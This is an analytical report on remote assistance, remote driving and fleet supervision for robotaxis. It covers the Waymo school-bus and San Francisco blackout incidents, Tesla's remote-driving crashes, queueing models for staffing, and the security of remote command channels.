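Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo told him only that its ADS can reject suggestions. The Austin case does not disprove Waymo's statement, but there, as at the red light in January 2024, the ADS had requested remote help with the same fact it needed to check the advice.

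Waymo can point to collision avoidance as a second layer of protection. In its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA, which concerned a different cause of the same kind of violation, it said that sensors and collision avoidance remained fully functional when the cars passed school buses. A car that failed to stop for a bus would therefore probably brake for a child it could detect, but the Santa Monica collision suggests that it would be much less likely to avoid one who ran out from behind the bus.

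Driving on can be wrong even when it is reasonable to believe the assistant. Suppose the ADS estimates a 60% chance that the signals are active, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After hearing "No", the ADS should lower its estimate to about 3%. A 3% chance of error may be acceptable when choosing a lane, but it is far too high when the mistake could kill a child and waiting takes less than a minute. A second "No" from another assistant would lower the estimate to about 0.06% if the two made mistakes independently. Since both would be watching the same video, the real improvement would be smaller.

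The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23. Its account of March 3 is preliminary, and the agency had apparently published no final report by late 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the work could take 12 to 14 months, so a finding on the cause may not come before early 2027. Waymo later said it had received no citations over school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

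### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Remote driving gives a person more control over the car and more opportunity to cause a crash directly. In May 2026 Tesla released the full text of 17 crash reports that it had previously asked NHTSA to redact. Two of them described crashes in Austin that happened while a remote operator was driving. Engadget reports that a safety monitor sat behind the wheel both times and that neither car had passengers.

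The car that hit a metal fence in July 2025 was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and Electrek reports that the crash caused an injury that did not require hospital treatment. In January 2026, another safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove that car into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h).

Both cars were travelling below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. With the delays in the basic example, a car at 8 mph still needs about 8 metres to stop. The limit makes a fatal impact much less likely but does not rule out serious harm. The Cruise car reached only 7.7 mph while dragging the pedestrian.

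UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports a later Electrek count of five crashes in total, including the collision with a tree stump in Houston. Two happened in August 2026. In Dallas, a remote operator tried to drive a Model Y between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV and hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, another Model Y hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. Both crashes caused only property damage.

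Latency can hardly explain the Dallas collision, because a car moving at 0.4 mph travels only about 9 centimetres in half a second. The operator more likely misjudged the gap, perhaps because the cameras did not show the corners of the car clearly. Better cameras or distance sensors around the bodywork would address that.

The five cases are a small part of the 36 robotaxi incidents that Tesla has reported, and they are not a fair sample of remote driving. Operators take over when the ADS is already stuck, often in a tight space where a driver in the car might also scrape something. Even without a crash rate, the cases undermine the idea that a remote driver is automatically a safe fallback.

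### Automated remote monitors

Software can monitor every car continuously, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. If an automated monitor at a data centre took 0.2 seconds to detect a danger and the network added 0.5 seconds, the car would stop in 26 metres at 50 km/h and 91 metres at 105 km/h. These distances are much closer to those for the onboard emergency brake than to those for the remote person.

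A monitor that uses only the car's own sensor data would react faster on board the car than remotely, and it would keep working if the connection failed. A remote monitor is therefore worth having mainly when it has information from outside the car, such as a highway agency's list of closed lanes or images from a fixed camera.

Krecht and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by placing a stationary obstacle in the path of a self-driving car and flying a drone nearby. The drone detected the obstacle with its own lidar and sent the position to the car, which could then plan a way round before its own sensors would have found the obstacle. Sending only the position took little bandwidth, but the clocks on the drone and the car had to agree closely, since a timing error could put the obstacle in the wrong place. The test involved one planned obstacle, so it does not show how well such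 a system would work among moving traffic.

A monitor that uses the car's cameras and similar training data may share the car's blind spots. Suppose the car misses one hazard in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss only one hazard in a million. But if half of the hazards that the car misses are also invisible to the monitor, both miss about one in 20,000. The monitor then cuts missed hazards by about half instead of 99%.

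Companies can reduce this overlap by using different sensors, different training data and a separate development team. They can also measure it directly by replaying recordings of the car's real mistakes and counting how many the monitor catches. A high score on ordinary traffic would be weak evidence that the monitor catches these mistakes, because the car already handles ordinary traffic well.

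Waymo's school bus recall is a rare example of how a company's monitoring works in practice. Software that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 sometimes judged that one of its cars waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved it on. On September 22, one car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove past while the bus's stop arm was out. Waymo found the event through what it calls field monitoring, and only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault.

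The first citation followed three days later. The rate of such events rose, and engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo began installing a repair on November 5. By November 14 its cars had received 12 citations for the fault. Monitoring helped the company find the defect, but it did not stop the cars as they passed the buses. The recall report does not specify how much of the monitoring was automatic.

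A monitor that can stop cars by itself must also raise very few false alarms. If 4,000 cars each drove 20 hours a day, one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would cause 80 needless stops a day, some of them on freeways. A monitor that only alerts a person avoids those stops but brings back the delay while that person responds.

Slowing the car first may be a sensible compromise when the evidence is uncertain. If the monitor reduces a car's speed from 105 to 50 km/h and alerts a supervisor, the distance needed for a remote stop falls from 129 metres to 44. A false alarm would then usually delay the passenger a little, although a car that slows sharply on a freeway can still surprise the driver behind.

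## How many supervisors a fleet needs

Even when an error unfolds slowly, a remote supervisor can help only if one is free. The number of supervisors a fleet needs depends mainly on whether they watch the cars continuously or wait for requests. If each supervisor watches two cars, a fleet of 1,200 needs 600 supervisors on duty at once, and that number grows in proportion to the fleet. If the cars request help instead, a much smaller team can cover the fleet, because most cars don't need help at any given moment.

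### Load, waiting and shared teams

The load on a team is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose each of the 1,200 cars requests help once every two hours, and an agent takes 30 seconds to handle each request. The fleet then sends 600 requests an hour, which need 300 minutes of work, so five agents are busy on average. Engineers call this a load of 5 erlangs, after Agner Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges.

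Five agents would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. A formula known as Erlang C gives the chance C that a new request finds every agent busy and has to wait. For a load a and a team of k agents, where k is greater than a:

- W = (a^k / k!) × k / (k − a)
- C = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(k−1)/(k−1)! + W)

The average wait over all requests is C × h / (k − a), where h is the handling time.

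In the example, 12 agents can serve all 1,200 cars, or 100 cars each, with only 0.6% of requests having to wait. If the company divided the cars into ten groups of 120, each with its own team, each team would need four agents to keep that share below 1%, or 40 in total. A single team can be smaller because a busy moment in one group usually coincides with a quiet one in another.

Keeping 12 desks occupied day and night would take nearly 60 employees, which is still a small staff for 1,200 cars. May Mobility told Senator Markey in a letter that its agents do just under seven hours of active work per shift. If each agent works five shifts a week, one desk would need about five people.

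The team in the example has plenty of spare capacity on a normal day, but it runs out abruptly when requests increase.

| Requests, compared with normal | Average number of agents busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 of 12 | 0.6% | Under 0.1 s |
| 2 times | 10 of 12 | 45% | 7 s |
| 2.3 times | 11.5 of 12 | 84% | 50 s |
| 2.4 times or more | All 12 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

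At twice the normal rate, most people would hardly notice the delay. Another 15% makes it seven times as long.

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that any agent can take any request. Independence is a reasonable assumption for double-parked vans, since a van in one street has no effect on a car across town. It is wrong when a common-cause failure or an outside event gives many cars the same problem.

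If the same 600 requests an hour arrive in six batches of 100, the average load is still 5, but the 12 agents need about four and a half minutes to clear each batch, and a request waits almost two minutes on average. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a study of remote operation for self-driving vehicles, concluded that, in general, batch size affects performance more than the arrival rate does. A company that plans its staffing from average request rates can therefore have far too few agents on an evening when requests arrive in large batches.

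### Supervising only the risky merges

Companies could also decide in advance which moments need a human supervisor. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) models this for self-driving cars merging onto a highway, a common maneuver that can cause deadly crashes.

In their scheme, software calculates how far each vehicle could travel in the next t seconds at maximum acceleration. The distance is vt + ½at², where v is the vehicle's current speed and a is its maximum acceleration. If both the merging car and a vehicle on the highway could reach the merge point within that time, a remote supervisor takes control until the merge is over. Otherwise the car merges without supervision. The researchers set t at 5 to 8 seconds to give the supervisor time to take over safely.

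A merging car can't wait in a queue for a supervisor, so they used a different formula, Erlang B. It gives the share of merges that find every supervisor busy and go unsupervised:

P = (a^k / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^k/k!)

If risky merges are independent of one another, a team of 14 with a load of 5 would leave fewer than one in 1,000 unsupervised, and a team of 20 would leave fewer than one in a million. An unsupervised merge need not end in a crash, because the calculation assumes worst-case acceleration for every vehicle.

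Cooperation between cars reduces the load further. A self-driving car already on the highway can tell the merging car where it is going, and can slow down to open a gap, which also holds back the human drivers behind it. In one worked example with five cooperating cars, each human-driven vehicle was about 22% less likely to trigger supervision, or about 44% less likely if the human drivers tended to bunch up behind those cars. A larger fleet has more merges to supervise but also more cars that can help, so it needs fewer supervisors per car.

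That model used an idealised single-lane ring road with free-flowing traffic. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) tested the idea on more realistic traffic. They used vehicle counts from California's freeway sensors for Wednesday, August 1, 2018, to simulate a full day, second by second, on the interstates of three counties, a network with 1,097 merge points. They then assumed that 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles drove themselves and counted the supervisors needed at the busiest moment.

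These are the results for a 25% share:

| County | Self-driving cars on the interstates at the peak | Supervisors for every merge | Supervisors for risky merges only | The same, with cooperating cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 3,406 | 42 | 24 | 24 |
| San Bernardino | 3,400 | 46 | 22 | 20 |
| Los Angeles | 5,067 | 38 | 32 | 25 |

In Los Angeles, one supervisor could serve about 160 cars without cooperation and 200 with it. At a 75% share, those numbers rose to about 230 and 400. In every county and at every share, cooperating cars needed over 99% fewer supervisors than a system with one supervisor per car.

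Most of that reduction comes from supervising cars only when they merge, which cuts the number of supervisors in Los Angeles from 5,067 to 38. Supervising only the risky merges lowers it by another six, and cooperation by seven more. The result therefore depends on the assumption that cars need no supervision between merges. If a car misreads a closed lane two miles after joining the freeway, no supervisor will be watching it.

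The scheme does have one advantage over ordinary remote assistance, in that the car does not have to detect that it is about to make a mistake. The positions and speeds of the vehicles trigger supervision instead. The 2021 paper suggests using the same principle at school entrances or roadworks.

Supervisors in the simulation never tire, take a break or make a mistake. They also drive the car remotely at freeway speed, which the American robotaxi companies do not allow. The evidence that a supervisor can take over in five seconds is encouraging but indirect. In a review of 129 studies of people taking control from an automated system, more than 80% of the average takeover times were below five seconds. At Cruise, remote staff answered 98% of sessions within three seconds, but answering a session takes less time than understanding the scene and taking control.

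The simulation also covers only one ordinary weekday. Even then, Los Angeles needed about eight supervisors on average but 32 at its peak, during an afternoon spike that the researchers called hard to predict. Sharing supervisors among the three counties reduced the total needed, and the reduction grew as the researchers required higher reliability. A regional storm or power cut would make sharing less useful, because all three counties could need more supervisors at once.

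City driving can give remote agents much more work than merging does. Hickert and colleagues cite a report that Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. At an average of 15 mph, that is once every 10 to 20 minutes. If each intervention took 30 seconds, a fleet of 1,200 cars would keep 30 to 60 agents busy on average, compared with five in the earlier example. Waymo had roughly one agent on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026, but that ratio does not measure how busy the agents were.

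### The blackout of December 20, 2025

Requests to supervisors are not always independent, as a blackout in San Francisco showed. On a Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its fleet in a January 30 filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Three weeks earlier, its representative had kept the number of stoppages confidential and told the commission only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

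Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote agent to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages.

Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the next few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to recall some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and the agents fell behind. Cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and tried to park the cars or get them back to depots. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

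Waymo did not explain why the trouble began five hours after the first lights failed. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret. The outage may also have spread, or traffic may have grown heavier.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, almost two per car. California uses this term for stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. At two minutes or more each, the stops totaled at least 53 hours. The total could be several times higher, but Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted.

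Waymo gave several reasons not to treat the 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and those cars may have stopped because of congestion, erratic drivers or a vehicle waiting in front. Without an expert review of each stop, no one can be sure that the car needed the help it received. The retrievals also included cars parked out of the way. These are fair objections to the total, but Waymo has the records that would settle them.

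A summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so the figure must be the number of stops rather than vehicles.

### Blocked crews and a busy hotline

The city's own account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, the fire department and the emergency managers. They identified three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

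- At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to let other units in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m. a car blocked Grant Avenue and held up a unit on its way to another fire. A dispatcher who called Waymo for help was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city had first told the companies to avoid the area.

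Waymo runs a telephone hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. In an earlier incident, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response.

The dispatchers had little time to spare. They received 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40% more than usual, although the large majority did not involve self-driving cars.

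The city also found 42 separate reports of incidents involving self-driving vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes these numbers are far too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

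Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides stops new trips, but it leaves hundreds of cars on the street, and many may have to cross more dark junctions to reach a depot.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and attributed its slow responses, both on the hotline and to its cars, to the surge in requests. Koopman told Fortune soon after the blackout that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline largely supports him, since the company kept the service running for almost an hour after requests surged. But its engineers had designed cars that would all send the same query in a blackout, so the software contributed to the overload.

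### How a backlog forms: an illustration

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a surge can overwhelm a team. The inputs are assumptions, because Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose that all 829 cars are in the blackout area at once, and that each drives for 4 minutes before it has to stop and ask for help. Assume also that an agent takes 30 seconds per request, and that all 70 agents, the number Waymo (2026) gave for its worldwide operation, are free to help cars in San Francisco.

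Together the agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If the agents are never idle, each car gets one answer every 829/140 = 5.9 minutes. It drives for 4 of those minutes and stands still for the other 1.9, so at any moment about 269 of the 829 cars are stationary.

The other 560 cars are moving, and that number cannot rise unless the agents work faster or the cars need help less often. The team can keep up with at most 630 cars, and each car the company adds beyond that leaves one more stopped in the street.

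| Change to the illustration | Average stop | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 min | 269 |
| Cars drive 8 minutes between requests | 0.5 min | 49 |
| Cars drive 2 minutes between requests | 3.9 min | 549 |
| Each request takes 60 seconds | 7.8 min | 549 |
| Only 35 agents are free | 7.8 min | 549 |
| The fleet doubles to 1,658 cars | 7.8 min | 1,098 |

Halving the requests leaves almost no cars stationary, while doubling the fleet quadruples the number of stationary cars. Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area by September 2026, and about 640 would stand still if they were all in the blackout area.

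The illustration probably has too many requests. At 140 a minute, the agents would answer 8,400 in an hour, but Waymo said its cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that whole Saturday. The cars crossed many of those without trouble. If a backlog formed at a much lower request rate, the agents must have been clearing far fewer than 140 a minute. Perhaps most of them were busy with other cities and other tasks, or each check took much longer than 30 seconds.

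Other inputs produce a similar jam, so an outsider can't work out the staffing from the size of the jam. With 20 agents, 60 seconds per request and 30 minutes of driving between requests, the average stop lasts 11.5 minutes and about 229 cars stand still. The agents answer only 1,200 requests an hour, which fits Waymo's count of stoppages better. At the March hearing, city supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote operators to cars, and its representatives declined to give it.

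### Extra staff and earlier alarms

In the main illustration, Waymo would need about 92 agents to keep up with the requests, 22 more than it has, and a few more to keep waits short. Paying the extra agents to sit idle on ordinary days would be expensive. A company could instead train employees in other jobs to step in. But Waymo's agents need certification for each type of request, so it would have to train these reserves well in advance.

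They would also have to start very quickly. In the illustration, the number of stationary cars nearly reaches its final level within about 12 minutes, so staff who arrive after half an hour can help clear the jam but are too late to prevent it.

Waymo's agents work from a general pool, which requires fewer people on normal days but means that a surge of requests in one city can delay cars in others. If San Francisco's cars fill the queue, an unrelated request from a car in Phoenix may have to wait. The company could reserve some agents for other cities, but delays in San Francisco would then be longer. It could also answer the most urgent requests first, such as those from a car in front of a fire station. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

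The emergency hotline would be much cheaper to fix. The dispatchers' 31 calls took up 156 minutes over five hours, enough to occupy one person about half the time, even if all the time on hold counts as work. By the Erlang C formula, three dedicated staff could have answered about 98% of those calls immediately. The real share would be lower, since such calls tend to cluster and other callers may need the line too, but dispatchers would still have been spared most of the wait. The hotline staff would also need authority to get the car moved, because a prompt answer won't help an ambulance much if the road stays blocked.

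Waymo now has automatic alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights. On December 20, such an alert could have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension, but it would not have helped in the five hours before the surge, when the lights were already going out. An alarm based on the number of dark signals, or on the utility's outage map, could have warned the company that afternoon, and it could then have sent fewer cars into the area while its agents were still keeping up.

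Such an early warning would sometimes be wrong, and passengers would lose rides during an outage the cars could have handled. A gradual response would reduce the number of lost rides. Zoox says it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time, so it could offer fewer cars before the queue becomes unmanageable.

### Fewer requests

Waymo can now also flag a region as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer requests. In the illustration, doubling the driving time between requests from 4 to 8 minutes helps more than adding 22 agents, because it leaves a large margin of capacity, while the extra agents provide just enough. The longer interval also takes effect immediately for every car in the region.

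The flag helps only with the kind of emergency it describes. An earthquake could cut the power but also bring down buildings and break gas pipes, and the cars might then send supervisors dozens of different questions. Waymo described the repair in its January filing but included no test results.

Reducing requests can also create a danger if a company cuts its staff to match. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, software improvements have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, and the company expects its staffing to change accordingly. Suppose normal requests fall to a tenth and Waymo cuts its team from 70 agents to 7. On most days seven would be enough. But if a new kind of emergency made every car stop for help after 4 minutes of driving, the seven agents would clear 14 requests a minute and about 773 of the 829 cars would stand still. The company should therefore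 base its emergency staffing on the worst plausible surge, even when ordinary demand falls.

### Linking fleet size to emergency capacity

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's driverless fleet. Companies would consult local agencies about the plans, test them in exercises when asked, and update them whenever the fleet or service area grows. They would also give local authorities data on the number, length and location of stoppages on request. Waymo told the commission that its rulemaking did not need to address any safety or reliability issue from the blackout, partly because the company had already identified improvements.

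The city has the better argument, at least on testing and disclosure. Its officials can't judge the repairs without knowing where the cars stopped and for how long. The data might reveal something about Waymo's operations to competitors, but the stops happened on public streets and affected emergency crews.

A stricter rule, similar to the permit conditions that Koopman and Cummings want for large fleets, would limit each company to the number of cars it has shown it can handle. In the illustration, the limit would be 630 cars, or about 1,190 if the blackout flag doubled the driving time between requests. A company could prove its capacity by replaying the requests from December 20 to its agents, scaled up to the size of its planned fleet, without telling them the date of the exercise in advance. California could then base the limit on the measured response times instead of the company's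 promises.

Such a limit could cause more injuries than it prevents if robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, because it would keep some robotaxis off the road every day to prepare for a rare blackout. A test based on the last emergency may also not cover a different kind. A more proportionate rule would let the fleet grow but require the company to withdraw cars from an affected area at a tested rate, before its agents reach full capacity.

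The test should include the people who collect stranded cars. About 4% of the December stops, or as many as 64, ended in a manual retrieval. Ten field crews spending 30 minutes on each car would need more than three hours to clear 64 cars, even if every crew could drive straight from one car to the next. In a blackout, the crews have to get through the same traffic as ambulances.

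## Remote access as a security risk

A company can pull hundreds of cars out of a blackout area within minutes only if it has a command that all of them receive and carry out. Anyone who steals that command can take the same cars off the road when there is no emergency. Remote supervision always involves this trade-off, because a channel that can stop or steer a car when its software fails must be able to override that software, and can therefore also override it when it is driving well.

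A company can give the channel less power, but each restriction also takes away something a supervisor might need.

### What a thief could do with each command

The table ranks four kinds of command by the harm a thief could do with them across a fleet if the cars accepted them as genuine, starting with the least harmful.

| Command | What a thief could do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give wrong answers, such as that a red light is green | He has to wait until a car asks, and the car still avoids obstacles it detects |
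| Route change | Deliver a passenger to robbers, or gather cars outside a hospital | The cars still drive normally |
| Stop command | Halt many cars at once, some of them in junctions or on freeways | The cars stay put, and crews can clear them |
| Remote driving | Steer cars into people | Any limits on speed, and on when a car accepts control |

For a single car, a false answer to the car's question can be more dangerous than a false order to stop, because it sets the car moving. Someone with stolen remote access could deliberately give the kind of wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

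Remote driving comes last because an attacker needs no skill to cause a crash. Someone who only wants to send the same steering command to every car that will accept it doesn't need good video or a fast connection. Tesla's 10 mph cap helps a great deal, since a car at that speed has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 40 mph. But the cap protects people only if the car enforces it, because an attacker who controls a server could remove a cap enforced there. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey says the automated driving system grants the remote operator access, which suggests that the check runs on the car.

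Some lesser commands also need protection. Tesla's operators can unlock a car's doors and reboot its systems, and either could be dangerous in moving traffic. The company told Markey that it may restrict some functions depending on the car's situation.

### Stops and dangerous motion

Jamming the link is the crudest threat and the least likely to make a car drive dangerously. A transmitter near the road drowns out the mobile signal, but it cannot forge a command. The car may pull over when it loses contact, but if it keeps driving, the company cannot stop it if something else goes wrong.

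An attacker with a stolen staff account can stop a vehicle or make it move dangerously, depending on the account's permissions. Waymo requires a hardware-based sign-in on company computers, so a password alone would not be enough. Agents can use only the tools for which they hold a certificate, and they cannot access the system that enforces this limit. Someone who hijacked a computer after an agent had signed in would bypass the sign-in check but would still be limited to that agent's tools.

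An insider already has the computer, the badge and the permission. May Mobility records its agents' screens and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week, but both measures work mainly after the event. A deliberate wrong answer also looks much like a mistake. If a company sent one request in 50, chosen at random, to a second agent as a check, an insider who gave 100 false answers would have about an 87% chance of having at least one checked. If he waited for one opportunity to do serious harm, the chance would be only 2%.

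A compromised supplier could do the most damage. Suppliers may write the software on the agents' screens, staff the centres or run the platform that distributes updates. An attacker who controlled the screen software could change commands after honest agents had sent them. An attacker who controlled the update platform might change how every car drives, if they could also get past the signature check.

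An attacker could deceive an honest supervisor by replacing live video with a recording of an empty crossing, and the supervisor might then clear the car to drive towards somebody. A fake pedestrian would only cause a needless stop. Six of the seven companies told Markey that they encrypt their remote communications, so an attacker would probably have to get into the car or the backend to alter the video. That access might offer more direct ways to do harm, but with false video the records would show only an employee making an ordinary mistake. To guard against this, the car could sign and time-stamp each image as it leaves the camera, so that the supervisor's screen could reject old or altered ones.

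### The Yutong buses in Oslo

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested how much access a manufacturer keeps to the vehicles it sells. It took two electric buses, a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL, into an isolated space inside a mountain. A photograph from the test published in Newsday is dated August 14, and Ruter published its results in late October.

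Yutong could connect to each of its buses over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter did not claim that Yutong could steer one. The buses' cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air.

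Some accounts made stronger claims than Ruter did. The report in Fortune (2025) opens by stating that the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely, and only later adds "in theory". *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says Ruter concluded that the buses were a national security risk, but Ruter's own statement is more restrained. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) notes in Yutong's favour that the systems were less well hidden than a deliberate back door would probably be.

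Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". It told the trade press, as reported in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, that it updates software only with the operator's explicit approval and that these updates cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. It stores data from vehicles in the European Union on encrypted servers in Frankfurt.

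Yutong's reply mostly describes what the company does, while Ruter was asking what the connection would allow. Both accounts could be largely true if Yutong sends only harmless updates through a connection that could carry harmful ones. But they disagree about whether the connection reaches the power supply, and Ruter is more convincing on this point because it examined an actual bus. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, so an outsider might have exploited Yutong's access even if Yutong never meant any harm. The platform's provider has since fixed the weaknesses.

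Norway's transport ministry responded by meeting Ruter to discuss a solution. In Britain, the Department for Transport began an inquiry with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to heise online's *Investigation*. In a letter of June 2026, summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026), the government said that about 600 buses in England, or 2% of the total, were made by Yutong, and described the risk as managed. It relied on assessments by its vehicle certification agency and a trade body, and said that workshops installed the updates by hand. This closes the wireless update route, but not necessarily any diagnostic connection.

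Danish authorities considered removing the SIM cards. They found that this could prevent remote control but would also disable key operational systems, according to Catenaa, a minor news site whose account warrants some caution.

Ruter chose a less drastic remedy. The bus's critical systems have only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter can easily isolate the bus. It is also introducing a way to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach the bus. This suits an ordinary bus, whose driver can deal with emergencies. It would suit a robotaxi less well, because delaying every message for inspection would also delay an order to stop. A robotaxi's filter would have to let stop orders through and delay only software.

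Ruter compared the buses' technology to that of a car from 2016 and warned that the risk would grow as vehicles gained driver assistance and autonomy. The company that built a robotaxi's driving system often runs the service too, in which case no separate operator like Ruter inspects what the company sends to the vehicle.

### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Waymo is the only one of the seven American companies with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines, through outside contractors whom Waymo supervises. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Markey, a Democrat, and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, have raised concerns.

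At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Markey warned that the arrangement could introduce "tremendous cyber security vulnerabilities", SFist (2026) reported. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey later argued that foreign laws and standards might govern these centres instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings doubted that people had thought through the national security issues of remote operators seeing live footage from Washington, where Waymo hopes to start a service.

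These claims are about what could happen. Neither Markey's office nor Cummings cited a break-in, a leaked recording or a malicious command at a Philippine centre. Markey's office cited its own press release for its statement that overseas assistance brings serious security risks. The wrong answer about the Austin school bus came from Michigan, according to the NTSB. Moving the work to the United States would therefore not prevent harmful advice, although one error in Michigan doesn't prove that the Philippine centres are secure.

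In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo lists security measures including encrypted connections, hardware-based sign-in, restricted rooms and a ban on personal devices. Only a specialised team in the United States handles collisions or has the tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, so staff abroad do not have the most powerful command. Waymo also writes that the 2025 outside audit included cybersecurity, but does not describe how the auditor tested it. Waymo's spokesman said in August that the car controls itself and can reject any guidance it assesses as unsafe.

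A car's power to refuse advice addresses Markey's worry about control better than Cummings's worry about surveillance, because it does not stop someone from copying what the car's cameras show. Waymo's agents do not watch cars continuously, which limits what they can see. But Cummings expects cars to freeze at events like motorcades and security cordons, so the requests for help might well include pictures of them. The ban on personal devices makes copying harder but not impossible.

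Waymo could send requests from sensitive areas only to its American staff. That would answer much of the objection to overseas agents, but fewer agents would be available for those cars, and a motorcade that stopped dozens of cars could overload them. For the rest of the fleet, an agent's permissions and the company's ability to detect misuse probably matter more than the country where the agent works. However, distance makes it harder to take legal action against a dishonest employee, and a foreign government could put pressure on local staff. The results of break-in tests at each centre would help show how much the risk differs between them.

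### Limits on the channel

A company can build several limits into the channel, and most of them have a cost.

| Limit | What it prevents | What supervision loses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, expiring commands | Forged orders and replays of old ones | Genuine orders that arrive late |
| Two-person approval for fleet-wide orders | One thief or insider halting every car | Time, while the second person checks |
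| Rate limits | Rapid misuse of one account | Speed in a real emergency |
| Onboard rejection of unsafe commands | Advice to drive into something the car has detected | Correct orders that faulty software rejects |
| A channel that can only slow or stop the car | Direct orders to move or steer | Help for a car that is stuck |
| A safe response to a lost link | A car driving on indefinitely out of reach | Service when the signal fails |

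As with messages inside the car, authentication keeps out forged and recorded orders, but it does not stop someone using a stolen account. How long an order stays valid should depend on what it tells the car to do. An order to go ahead should expire within about a second, because an old one may send the car into a junction that has since filled with people. An old order to stop is usually only a nuisance, so it can stay valid for longer. If stop orders lasted ten seconds, a supervisor's order could still get through after a four-second dropout.

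Requiring two people to approve a shutdown adds little risk in most emergencies. A fleet of 4,000 cars averaging 15 mph covers a combined 1,000 miles in a minute. If a bad update caused one serious crash every 10,000 miles, waiting a minute for the second approval would carry roughly a one-in-ten chance of another crash. If a fault made cars fail within seconds, a minute would be far too long. The company could let one person halt the cars in a single district and require two to halt cars across a larger area.

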